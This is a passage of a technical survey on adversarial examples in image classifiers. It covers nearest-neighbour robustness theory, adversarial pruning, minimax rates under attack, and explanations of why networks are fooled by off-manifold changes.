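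For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, the formula gives a k of about 22,700, ignoring constants. That is more than a third of the training set and nearly four times the number of examples of any one digit, so most of the neighbours voting on an image would always come from other classes. MNIST would need around 150 million images for k to fall to 1% of the training set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call values of this order too high to use in practice, and they left open whether robustness requires them.

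A later result requires far fewer neighbours, but for a different kind of robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, let the safe region vary from input to input. The classifier should give an input's label to every point that is closer to that input than to any place where the other label is at least as likely. This requires a large safe region where the classes are far apart and a small one where they are close. They proved that k-NN approaches this goal on every data distribution if k grows faster than log n, and that slower growth fails on some distributions.

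A rough count shows why k must grow at least in proportion to log n to make even one wrong vote unlikely. The chance that a vote among k neighbours is wrong shrinks exponentially with k, while the number of different neighbourhoods grows as a power of n. The constant of proportionality increases as η approaches one half, so no fixed multiple of log n works everywhere.

The theorem describes how fast k must grow with the size of the training set, so it does not show that 12 neighbours are enough for MNIST, even though the natural logarithm of 60,000 is only 11. Experiments with small k do not settle whether so few neighbours are enough either. Yang and colleagues found that changing 3-NN's prediction took a larger average change to the input than changing 1-NN's on all nine of their datasets (0.097 against 0.070 for the digits 1 and 7, for instance). But the 3-NN figures come from their 50-cell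 search, so the true minimums may be lower.

### Removing examples to create a gap

Another approach is to keep k small and clean up the training data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proposed a version of 1-NN that first identifies examples with reliable labels, meaning that a clear majority of the surrounding examples share the label and all the examples close by have the same reliable label. It keeps all of these and removes as few of the others as possible so that no two remaining examples with different labels are within a chosen distance of each other.

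Yang and colleagues simplified this into adversarial pruning. Given a radius r, the method removes the fewest training examples needed so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. A classifier such as 1-NN then trains on the rest.

To find the examples to remove, the method draws a graph in which every example is a node and a line joins any two that are too close and have different labels. It then looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every line. For example, if a stray 4 lies too close to six 9s, removing the 4 eliminates six lines. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the best set efficiently. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. An imperfect solution may remove more training data than needed, but it separates the remaining classes equally well,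 so robustness doesn't suffer.

The triangle inequality shows how much protection pruning gives to a new input. Let a be the distance from the input to the closest remaining example of the right class. Every remaining wrong-class example is at least 2r from that example, and therefore at least 2r − a from the input. So the hypothesis margin is at least

((2r − a) − a) / 2 = r − a.

After pruning, an input very close to a training example of the correct class is safe against changes of nearly r. If the closest such example is more than r away, pruning doesn't guarantee any robustness for that input.

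The table gives results for 1-NN with r = 0.3 and changes measured in L-infinity. Yang and colleagues compressed each clothing or digit image to 25 numbers and scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1. They averaged the smallest change over 100 correctly labelled test examples and measured accuracy on 200 test examples.

| Dataset | Examples kept | Accuracy before and after | Average smallest change before and after |
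|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5%, 96.5% | 0.070, 0.097 |
| Dresses and sandals | 10,477 of 12,000 | 100%, 98.0% | 0.075, 0.089 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| Two crescents | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0%, 84.0% | 0.058, 0.161 |
| Diabetes records | 379 of 568 | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |

Pruning made 1-NN more robust in every case and by the largest factors where the classes overlapped most. For the digits, the average smallest change stayed far below 0.3, which is expected if most test images are some distance from any training image. The best radius depends on the data. For the crescents, r = 0.1 gave nearly the same robustness as r = 0.3 (0.151) and reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point. At r = 0.5, pruning left only 6,000 of the T-shirt and shirt images, and accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than guessing.

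Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust on eight of the nine datasets, likely because it adds attacked examples with their original labels. These lie at or beyond the old boundary, near examples of the other class, so the training set has more close pairs with different labels.

Pruning also has a better theoretical target than a large k, which aims to make k-NN as robust as the Bayes classifier. That is of little use if the Bayes classifier is fragile. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2020 paper describes inputs on a line where the more likely label alternates over distances shorter than r. The Bayes classifier follows every alternation, so its robust accuracy at radius r is zero. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust accuracy of 50%.

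Yang and colleagues therefore defined the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. Its regions for different classes are at least 2r apart and cover as many correctly labelled inputs as possible. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem for the training examples instead of the full distribution. In 2020, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that k-NN after pruning, even with k = 1, approaches the robust accuracy of the r-optimal classifier as the training set grows, whether or not the classes overlap. The guarantee covers changes slightly smaller than r, and the proof does not show how much data is needed. On a noisy version of the crescents, the robust accuracy of pruned 1-NN levelled off at about 80%.

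### What a boundary costs

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, gave rates for how quickly the robust error can fall. They define the adversarial excess risk E(r) of a classifier f as its error rate under the worst L2 changes to the input of size up to r, minus the Bayes classifier's error rate without an attack. E(0) is therefore the ordinary excess risk. They also define B(r) as the probability that a random input lies within distance r of the decision boundary, meaning that f gives a different label to some point within that distance.

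For every classifier with two labels and every distribution, they proved that

½ (E(0) + B(r)) ≤ E(r) ≤ E(0) + B(r).

A classifier's excess risk under attack is at most the sum of its ordinary excess risk and the probability that an input lies within distance r of its boundary, and at least half that sum. If the ordinary excess risk is 1% and 10% of inputs lie within r of the boundary, the excess risk under attack is between 5.5% and 11%.

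The proof works one input x at a time. If f gives the same label everywhere within r of x, an attack cannot change the label, and x contributes only its ordinary excess risk. If f gives both labels within r of x, the attacker can produce an error whatever the true label is. The Bayes classifier would err at x with probability between 0 and ½, so the excess risk at x is between ½ and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the two bounds.

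The same formula explains why 1-NN fails on noisy data. When one label in ten is wrong, its ordinary excess risk approaches only 8% as the training set grows. But its boundary surrounds every wrongly labelled example, so B(r) approaches 100% for any fixed r.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out the best guarantee that any method can offer, which statisticians call the minimax rate. It depends on how smooth η is and how often η is close to one half. A number β measures the smoothness, with β = 1 meaning that η can change no faster than some fixed rate. A number α controls the uncertain cases: the share of inputs for which η is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α. If η is equally smooth in every direction and αβ is less than 1, the smallest achievable excess risk is, up to constants,

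n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the usual error from learning from n examples, and it falls as the training set grows. The second is the error added by the attack, and it remains even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly. If αβ is greater than 1, the second term is proportional to r. When η is smoother in some directions than others, the first term depends on a kind of average smoothness, while the second depends only on the least smooth direction.

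With β = 1 and α = ½, the sum is n^(−1.5/(d+2)) + r^0.75. Halving the first term takes four times as much data in one dimension and 256 times as much in ten. The theorem assumes that inputs fill the whole d-dimensional cube, so for MNIST d would have to be 784, and the first term would hardly fall as n grows. If digits lie near a manifold of about ten dimensions, this rate is far too pessimistic, but the theorem does not cover that case.

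The attack term comes from a trade-off that every classifier faces with small pockets of the other class, where η crosses one half and comes back within an interval of width h. Ignoring the pocket adds about h^(β+1) to the ordinary error, while drawing a boundary around it exposes inputs to attack and adds about r. The two increases are equal when h is r^(1/(β+1)). When β = 1, this width is √r, so for attacks of size 0.01 a classifier should smooth over pockets narrower than about 0.1.

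Ignoring real pockets reduces accuracy on clean inputs, so in some cases no classifier can achieve both the best ordinary and the best adversarial rate. Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2). The best adversarial excess risk falls as n^(−3/8), but for methods that also achieve the best ordinary rate, it falls only as n^(−1/3). The ratio between the two grows slowly with n and is about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

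The method that achieves these rates fits a separate polynomial to η in each cell of a grid, rather than classifying by nearest neighbours. It chooses the cell sizes by testing candidates against attacks on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues compared a practical version of it with two pruned nearest-neighbour methods and two kinds of adversarially trained network on 569 breast cancer cases, using three measurements per case. Averaged over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, the polynomial method had an error rate of 6.4%, and the networks had 6.8% and 7.0%. Adversarial pruning with k-NN had 8.9%, and the earlier method of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had 9.6%. Both nearest-neighbour methods were worse than the polynomial method at every attack size, even though they should do well in three dimensions.

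## Why ordinary neural networks can be fooled by changes the data never show

Two classifiers can agree on every image in a dataset and still differ greatly in how small a change fools them. The three-pixel images show how. The right-class prototype was (1, 0, 0), the wrong-class prototype was (0, 1, 0), and the input was z = (0.9, 0.2, 0). The prototype rule chooses the right class whenever x₁ − x₂ is positive. Compare it with a linear rule that chooses the right class whenever

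x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃

is positive. If the third pixel is black in all the data, the extra term is always zero. The two rules then give every real image the same label, and no test on real images can distinguish them.

An attacker can easily tell the two rules apart. Both give z a score of 0.7. The shortest change that lowers the linear rule's score to zero runs opposite to its weights, (1, −1, −10), and has length 0.7/√102, or about 0.069. This change is about (−0.007, 0.007, 0.069), nearly all of it in the unused pixel. The prototype rule needs a change of (−0.35, 0.35, 0), which has length 0.495, about seven times as long.

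Many small weights have the same effect as one large weight of 10. With 100 unused pixels that each have a weight of −1, the shortest change is still 0.069 long, and no pixel changes by more than 0.007, or about two of the usual 256 brightness levels. If the weights of the unused pixels are random, the pattern of the change is also random and looks like faint noise.

### Why training leaves these weights in place

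Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the loss on the training images. For a linear rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the input image. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, the gradient for its weight is always 0, so the weight keeps its random initial value.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this argument to a small neural network with two classes:

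N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(⟨wᵢ, x⟩, 0).

Each of the m hidden units computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it on only if it is positive. The sign of the network's output N(x) gives the class. Training changes the hidden units' weights wᵢ but leaves each output weight uᵢ fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. For a training image x, the gradient for wᵢ is a multiple of x if the unit is active and zero if it is not. So if all the training images lie in a linear subspace, every update lies in it too, and the part of wᵢ at right angles to the subspace never changes.

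Suppose the images have d pixels and ℓ of the d dimensions are at right angles to the data. With the standard random starting weights, whose variance is 1/d, the untrained part of each wᵢ has a squared length of about ℓ/d. Melamed and colleagues proved that at any point of the subspace where k units are active, the slope of N in the steepest direction off the subspace is, with high probability, at least

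√(kℓ / (2md)).

If 784-pixel images lie in a 32-dimensional subspace and half the units are active, this slope is at least 0.49. Training on more images from the same subspace would not lower this bound.

A steep slope does not guarantee a successful attack, because units can switch on or off as the image changes. In a second theorem, Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a single direction, at right angles to the data, that can flip the label of any image in the subspace. The attacker moves along it one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which for 784 pixels allows at most three hidden units. They regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

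Their experiments go further than the proof. They projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on it, and divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks at right angles to the data's subspace needed larger changes to succeed, while attacks within the subspace needed about the same changes as before. Because the experiment altered the starting weights directly, it is good evidence that what remains of them after training causes part of the weakness.

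Another remedy is to penalise the squared size of the weights. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the untrained part of a weight by 1 − ηλ. This can be slow. If η is 0.01 and λ is 0.0001, 12,000 steps shrink that part by only about 1%.

Real images fit the assumptions only roughly. In MNIST, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images also vary slightly in most of the others, so training has some effect there. Melamed and colleagues left open what happens when the data lie on a curved manifold. A 1-NN classifier has no leftover weights of this kind, because it responds only to changes in directions along which the stored images differ.

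### How far attacked images stray from the manifold

To find out whether attacks on trained networks leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program generates its images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They measured an attacked letter's distance to the manifold as its distance to the closest image the program could produce with the same letter and typeface, which they found by searching over the program's settings.

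They had no such program for EMNIST, so they approximated the manifold around each test image by the flat subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. They then measured the distance from the attacked image to that subspace.

On both datasets, the distance from the changed image to the manifold was almost the same as the length of the change. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold was nearly always the original test image. The attacks therefore moved images off the manifold almost at right angles to it.

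A random change would give much the same result, because a random direction in a space of 784 dimensions has about 97% of its length outside any given 50-dimensional subspace. The measurements show that attacks do not need to follow the manifold, but not that networks are especially sensitive to leaving it.

In a more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues also attacked networks with changes that stayed on the manifold, by altering the settings of the FONTS program or of generative networks trained on each class of EMNIST. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, these attacks succeeded less often, in line with the falling error rate on ordinary test images. The success rate of unrestricted attacks hardly changed. Leftover weights would produce this pattern, since extra examples correct mistakes on realistic images but do not change the weights in directions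 where no example varies.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed an explanation for why the boundary gets so close to the data. In their model, training first pulls the boundary towards the whole image manifold, so that it runs alongside the manifold instead of cutting across it. Training then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each example ends up on the correct side. A cat image might lie just above the boundary and an image of another class just below it. The shortest way to change the label is then to move slightly up or down, at right angles to the manifold and so roughly at right angles to the direction of the other class. That would explain why the change doesn't look like the other class.

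Shamir and colleagues observed both phases when they trained small networks on points along a line in a plane, or on a plane in three-dimensional space. With CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, and an average distance does not show the boundary's shape.

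They also measured attacks on real images, approximating the manifold by the images an autoencoder can produce. The table gives the paper's ratios as percentages. Its last two columns compare attacks restricted to directions on or off the manifold with unrestricted attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Dimensions of approximate manifold | Part of the change along the manifold | Same for a random direction | Length of on-manifold attack | Length of off-manifold attack |
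|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 27% | 14% | 364% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 18% | 20% | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 18% | 15% | 570% | 102% |

Attacks restricted to the manifold needed changes about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones, while forbidding all movement along the manifold barely changed the length needed. These figures follow almost entirely from the third column, so they aren't strong evidence on their own that networks are unusually weak off the manifold. If a network's score changes linearly near the image, and the attack follows its gradient, an on-manifold attack on MNIST must be 1/0.27, or about 3.7, times as long as an unrestricted one. The same calculation gives about 5.6 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet, close to the measured values.

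The values in the third column are close to what a random direction would give. Shamir and colleagues note that a change shows a real preference for leaving the manifold only if its part along the manifold is smaller than that of a random change. Only CIFAR-10 meets that test, and by a small margin. On MNIST, the part along the manifold is twice that of a random change. So the measurements do not support the model's prediction that networks develop especially steep slopes at right angles to the manifold. They suggest that networks respond to off-manifold directions about as strongly as to any others. Since nearly all directions lead off the manifold, the steepest combination of them does too.

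That is enough to explain the contrast with prototype classifiers, which do not respond at all to directions in which their prototypes agree. It also means an attack on a network can contain a faint blend. Shamir and colleagues took a change that made a network classify an 8 as a 2 and kept only its on-manifold part, which darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8. In the full change, the much larger off-manifold part hid this darkening.

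The linear calculation describes the shortest change well but not the whole boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for successive changes, each as short as possible and at right angles to all the earlier ones. They found 50 per image, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly with each change. If the boundaries between the ten classes were flat, there could be at most nine such directions, so the real boundaries must curve around each image and stay close to it in many directions.

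### Errors on the manifold itself

The off-manifold account cannot explain every adversarial example. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. All the data lie on the spheres, so an attacker can stay on the manifold by rescaling each changed point to its original radius.

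One network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, was trained on 50 million points and then made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The on-manifold attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Even the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Nearly all the sphere's area therefore lies close to any equator one cares to draw. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points, on average, if they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But a cap containing 1% of the area has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, and a typical point lies near height 0.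 Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limits every classifier, whatever its design. If p is its accuracy on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23.

A simpler network shows how such errors can arise. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients, and it separates the spheres perfectly only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 20 million tests, although most of its coefficients were outside this range. The effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out at a random point, but an attacker can choose a point where they add up. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients fell within the range and the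 errors disappeared.

Unlike the images with unused pixels, the sphere data vary in every dimension. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so at each point only one direction leads off the manifold. Leftover weights therefore cannot explain the errors. The experiment also doesn't show that attackers would do better to stay on the manifold. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so even an ideal boundary midway between them is only 0.15 from the inner sphere, which is nearer than the on-manifold errors were.

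It is unclear how well the theorem applies to handwritten digits. If the manifold of a digit resembled a unit sphere in ten dimensions, the same formula would mean that, for a classifier with 1% errors, a point could be on average up to about 0.7 from its nearest error, which is no longer small compared with the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues also repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, and their attack found no errors.

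### The dispute over on-manifold attacks

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) challenged the off-manifold account on real images in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their main attack alters the input of a generative network trained to produce images of the correct class. The table shows the percentage of test images still labelled correctly under this attack and under an ordinary gradient attack.

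| Dataset | Training | Ordinary attack | Generative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.9 | 7.2 |

For networks with standard training, the figures do not support the conclusion. The ordinary attack was more effective on MNIST and ImageNet, and the generative attack was slightly more effective on CIFAR-10. For adversarially trained networks, the generative attack was far more effective on all three datasets.

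The comparison is uneven because the two attacks have different limits. The ordinary attack could change each MNIST pixel by at most 0.3. The generative attack could move the generator's input only a limited distance, but the resulting image could be far from the original. Its success is therefore compatible with Shamir and colleagues' finding that on-manifold attacks need larger changes. It also shows that adversarial training against small pixel changes gives little protection against larger, realistic ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained MNIST networks on both kinds of attacked image, accuracy stayed at about 96% under either attack.

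In their other experiment, they ranked directions by how much the training images of each class vary along them. They then restricted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network to either the top 500 directions or the bottom 500, with the same L2 limit for both. Accuracy under attack was 12% with the top directions and 22% with the bottom ones. They draw the same conclusion for an adversarially trained network, though in the sentence reporting its figures, the lower accuracy is for the bottom directions.

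The top 500 directions only roughly approximate the manifold. They form a flat subspace with far more dimensions than most estimates of the natural-image manifold, so a change can stay within the subspace and still produce something unlike any photograph. The experiment still suggests that a CIFAR-10 network responds more strongly to changes along directions in which images vary a lot than along an equal number in which they hardly vary.

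This conflicts with the dimpled manifold model's claim about steep slopes at right angles to the data, but not with the finding that the shortest changes leave the manifold, because a few sensitive directions on the manifold can have less combined effect than thousands of slightly less sensitive ones off it. The MNIST figures of Shamir and colleagues also fit this pattern, since the 16 manifold dimensions make up 2% of the space but account for about 7% of the squared length of the change.

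Stutz and colleagues also found on-manifold errors. They classed these as ordinary mistakes on realistic images that more training data can correct. The sphere results are consistent with this, although a network trained on the spheres may need an enormous amount of data before the last errors disappear.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues posed a more serious challenge to the idea of leftover weights. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people never notice. A network learns to use these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker fools the network by altering them.

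Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified, two-class version of the key experiment. The researchers trained one network, then changed each training image slightly so that the network gave it the wrong label. They trained a second network only on the changed images, with these wrong labels. In this second training set, every image that looked like a cat had the other class's label, and vice versa. Yet the second network labelled many unchanged test images correctly.

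Unused pixels alone could not produce this result. Suppose the first network is the rule x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃. The attack brightens the third pixel of right-class images, which are then labelled as the wrong class. A second network could learn from the third pixel, but that pixel is always black in real images, so it would not help classify them. The network could also learn from the first two pixels, but it would then do worse than guessing because their labels are reversed. The experiment can work only if the attack changes something that also differs between the classes in unchanged images.

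Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The first attack pushes cat images down through the boundary and images of the other class up through it, which creates a warped manifold. The second network's boundary follows this manifold and ends up in nearly the same place as the first network's. But a flat boundary through the original manifold would also separate the two shifted groups, and it would not separate the classes among unchanged images. The explanation therefore depends on the second network's boundary following the warped manifold closely, which they had observed directly only in two and three dimensions.

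On one account, a network responds to the patterns that attackers use by accident, because of weights left over from the start of training. On the other, the network learned those weights from faint but predictive patterns in the data, so removing them would reduce its accuracy somewhat. Both can be true of the same network. In MNIST, leftover weights are most plausible at background pixels that are always black. Photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so they can contain more faint patterns for a network to learn. When an attack exploits such patterns, the data do show what the attacker changes, though not in a way people can see.

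### How much of the space each class fills

More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network places in a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%.

They then measured how evenly the samples spread over the available directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the participation ratio is

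(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

The ratio equals 1 when all the variation is in one direction, and the number of dimensions when the variation is equal in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Most of the samples looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In an idealised model, each direction in which the set does not extend adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. A flat 20-dimensional set would be at a squared distance of about 509, close to the 512 expected between two random images, while a set that extends in all but 12 directions would be at 2.

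They tested the idea on 18 networks. The more robust the network, the lower the ratio tended to be, and the further random images were from the set. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250.

The method itself partly creates the link between the two measurements. Each search starts from noise, which already varies in every direction. If a short search is enough to make a network confident, the samples will still be mostly noise and the ratio will be nearly 3,072. In that case, the short distance causes the high ratio rather than the reverse.

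Nearest-neighbour classifiers also show that a class can fill a vast region without being easy to reach. In the earlier example of two parallel planes, the Voronoi cells extend without limit in directions that never affect the label. A network is vulnerable because its label does change in such directions. The samples still show what a network responds to. In the most robust network shown, with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, and these classes had the lowest ratios.

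### Why adversarially trained networks also produce blends

In the linear rule with the unused pixel, adversarial training (training on attacked images) shrinks the weight on the third pixel towards zero, because that weight never helps to classify a real image and makes every attack stronger. An L2 change of size ε can lower a linear score by ε times the length of the weight vector. With ε = 0.1, the worst change takes the score of z from 0.7 to −0.31 under the rule x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃, but only to 0.56 under x₁ − x₂. After the third weight is gone, the rule is a multiple of x₁ − x₂. It gives the same labels as the prototype rule, and the smallest change that fools it is the same blend.

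Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) generalise this argument in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They call a network off-manifold robust if random changes at right angles to the manifold cause only a small share of its total response to random changes. For very small changes δ, the response is approximately the inner product of δ with the gradient of the score. Averaged over random δ, the off-manifold share of the squared response then equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. So a network is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. The off-manifold share is 100/102, or 98%, for the rule with the unused pixel and zero for the prototype rule.

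Adversarial training makes no distinction between directions on and off the manifold, but it should still leave a network sensitive mostly to changes along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues point out that this training aims for both robustness and accuracy. Training for robustness discourages sensitivity in every direction, while training for accuracy favours it only where it helps to classify the data.

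A classifier of photographs should need to respond to only some of the ways photographs vary. Real backgrounds vary, for example, but responding to them doesn't help if they are unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues call the part of an image that carries information about its class the signal, and proved that the gradients of the Bayes classifier lie on the manifold of signals. This may be why some gradients look meaningful to people, but that is a hypothesis. In their experiments, networks trained for robustness in several ways were more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. The larger this difference was, the more a network's gradients resembled those of generative models. They also found that networks can be excessively robust, so stronger training does not keep improving the match.

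Shamir and colleagues credit Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues with first observing, in 2018, that the gradients of robust networks match human perception better than those of ordinary ones. By their account, large steps along a robust network's gradient made an image look more like the target class. Their own model could explain this. In it, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary, which makes the boundary farther away off the image manifold but leaves it about as far away along the manifold. The smallest change that crosses the boundary therefore has a larger on-manifold part.

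Blends can therefore appear in any classifier that hardly responds to directions in which the data do not vary, not only in nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers. A prototype classifier that uses pixel distances has this property by construction, but a network has to learn it and may learn it only partly. For example, the changes that fooled Schott and colleagues' adversarially trained network were visible but did not look like parts of digits, perhaps because training against L-infinity changes had left the network sensitive to larger changes in a few pixels.

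Robust networks and prototype classifiers can also differ in the classes they mix. Paiton and colleagues counted the wrong labels that appeared among the 50 changes they found for each photograph. After adversarial training, the boundary was flatter and further away, but the wrong labels were more varied than for an ordinary network in eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships. They interpret this as a weaker link between the classes that lie close to an image and the classes that resemble it in meaning. An attack on a robust network might therefore turn a photograph of a cat into a recognisable blend with a truck almost as readily as with a dog.

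## What a blended image does and does not show about the data manifold

An attacked image can visibly mix two digits and still lie well off the manifold of digit images. The smallest L2 change that alters a prototype classifier's decision is always a linear combination of stored images, and adding it to the input can move the input off a curved manifold.

### A blend that leaves the circle

Suppose that all natural inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, and that a classifier has one prototype for each of two classes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decision boundary is the line where the two coordinates are equal. The shortest change that moves (1, 0) to the boundary has length 0.707 and ends at (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of the two prototypes. This point is also 0.707 from the centre, so it lies 0.293 inside the circle.

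An attacker who must end on the circle has to move to (0.707, 0.707), at 45 degrees, a change of length 0.765. If the attacker can end inside the circle, the change can be about 8% shorter.

The blend stays in the plane, which is the span of the data, but leaves the circle, which is the manifold. How far it leaves depends on the angle φ between the input and the wall. The smallest change has length sin φ and ends 1 − cos φ inside the circle, so the departure from the circle, as a share of the length of the change, is

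(1 − cos φ) / sin φ = tan(φ/2).

This share is 41% in the example, where φ is 45 degrees. If the prototypes were only 10 degrees apart, φ would be 5 degrees and the share would be 4%. The blend would then be almost on the circle, but the two prototypes would be so alike that nobody could see it was a blend. On a curved manifold, a blend that is easy to see is therefore more likely to be far from the data than one that is hard to see.

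A blended image alone is not evidence about the shape of the data manifold, because the attack depends only on the prototypes, and the same two prototypes could represent very different data. If the data lay on the straight segment between them, the attacked point (0.5, 0.5) would be on the manifold. If the data formed two tight clusters around the prototypes, the attacked point would be the same, but no natural data would lie near it. Even prototypes made of random static would produce attacked images that mix them.

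Saralajew and colleagues claimed more cautiously that some of their attacked images resembled on-manifold samples more than off-manifold ones. This can be true in the circle example, where a change of length 0.707 straight out of the plane ends 0.707 from the circle, while the blend ends only 0.293 from it. But the blend is still off the circle, and being closer to the manifold than speckle would be is a much weaker property than being on it.

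### When an average does look like a real image

Much of the research on averaged images concerns mixup, which trains neural networks on weighted averages of random pairs of examples. If an average is 70% a 4 and 30% a 9, the network learns the label "70% 4 and 30% 9". *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) argues that mixup works by constraining the network off the manifold, where no real image has a label that conflicts with these mixed ones.

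Sometimes an average coincides with a real example that has a different label. Guo and colleagues call this manifold intrusion. In their MNIST illustration, an even mix of a 1 and a 5 looks like a handwritten 8, but mixup would label it half 1 and half 5. *GenLabel* (2022) defines intrusion as a collision with a third class, and reports that leaving out the colliding averages improved accuracy on various real datasets.

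To avoid intrusion, Guo and colleagues trained one network to choose the mixing weights and another to distinguish the blends from real images. On MNIST, the weights settled between about 0.497 and 0.507, and the distinguishing network's training loss fell to 0.002, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 99.8%. A network can therefore easily tell these nearly even blends from real digits. However, training pushed the network that chose the weights towards blends that are easy to detect, so the result may not extend to fainter ones, such as those that fool a prototype classifier when the input starts near the boundary.

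An average of examples from one class can still lie off the manifold. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that a mix of two distant examples can lie outside their class's region, and gives such mixes less weight in training. Similarly, on the circle, the midpoint of two points lies deeper inside when the points are further apart.

It is less clear how often intrusion happens. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the distance, in a network's internal representation, from averaged photographs to the nearest real image of any class not in the mix. The mean distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five mixing methods. The paper suggests that averages mostly fall in empty space between the classes. That is plausible, but the mean is hard to interpret without the distances between real images of different classes,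 and it can hide rare intrusions. In text, *inversedMixup* (2026) turned averaged representations back into sentences and used a language model to judge which ones showed intrusion. Intrusion was most common near an even mix.

After the smallest successful attack on a prototype classifier, no prototype of any wrong class is closer to the attacked image than the closest right-class prototype. If one were closer, a smaller change would have been enough to change the classifier's output. So if the smallest attack on a 1 blends it with a 5 and the result looks like an 8 to a person, every 8 among the prototypes must still be at least as far from the image as the closest 1. Either the classifier has no prototype for that kind of 8, or pixel distance fails to match the image to it.

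### Why the usual measurements can mislead

Saralajew and colleagues judged their images by eye. Measuring each image's distance to the manifold would give better evidence, but a method that works for neural networks can be circular for a nearest-neighbour classifier. For example, Stutz and colleagues replaced the EMNIST manifold with a flat subspace through the original image and the 50 nearest neighbours of the attacked image.

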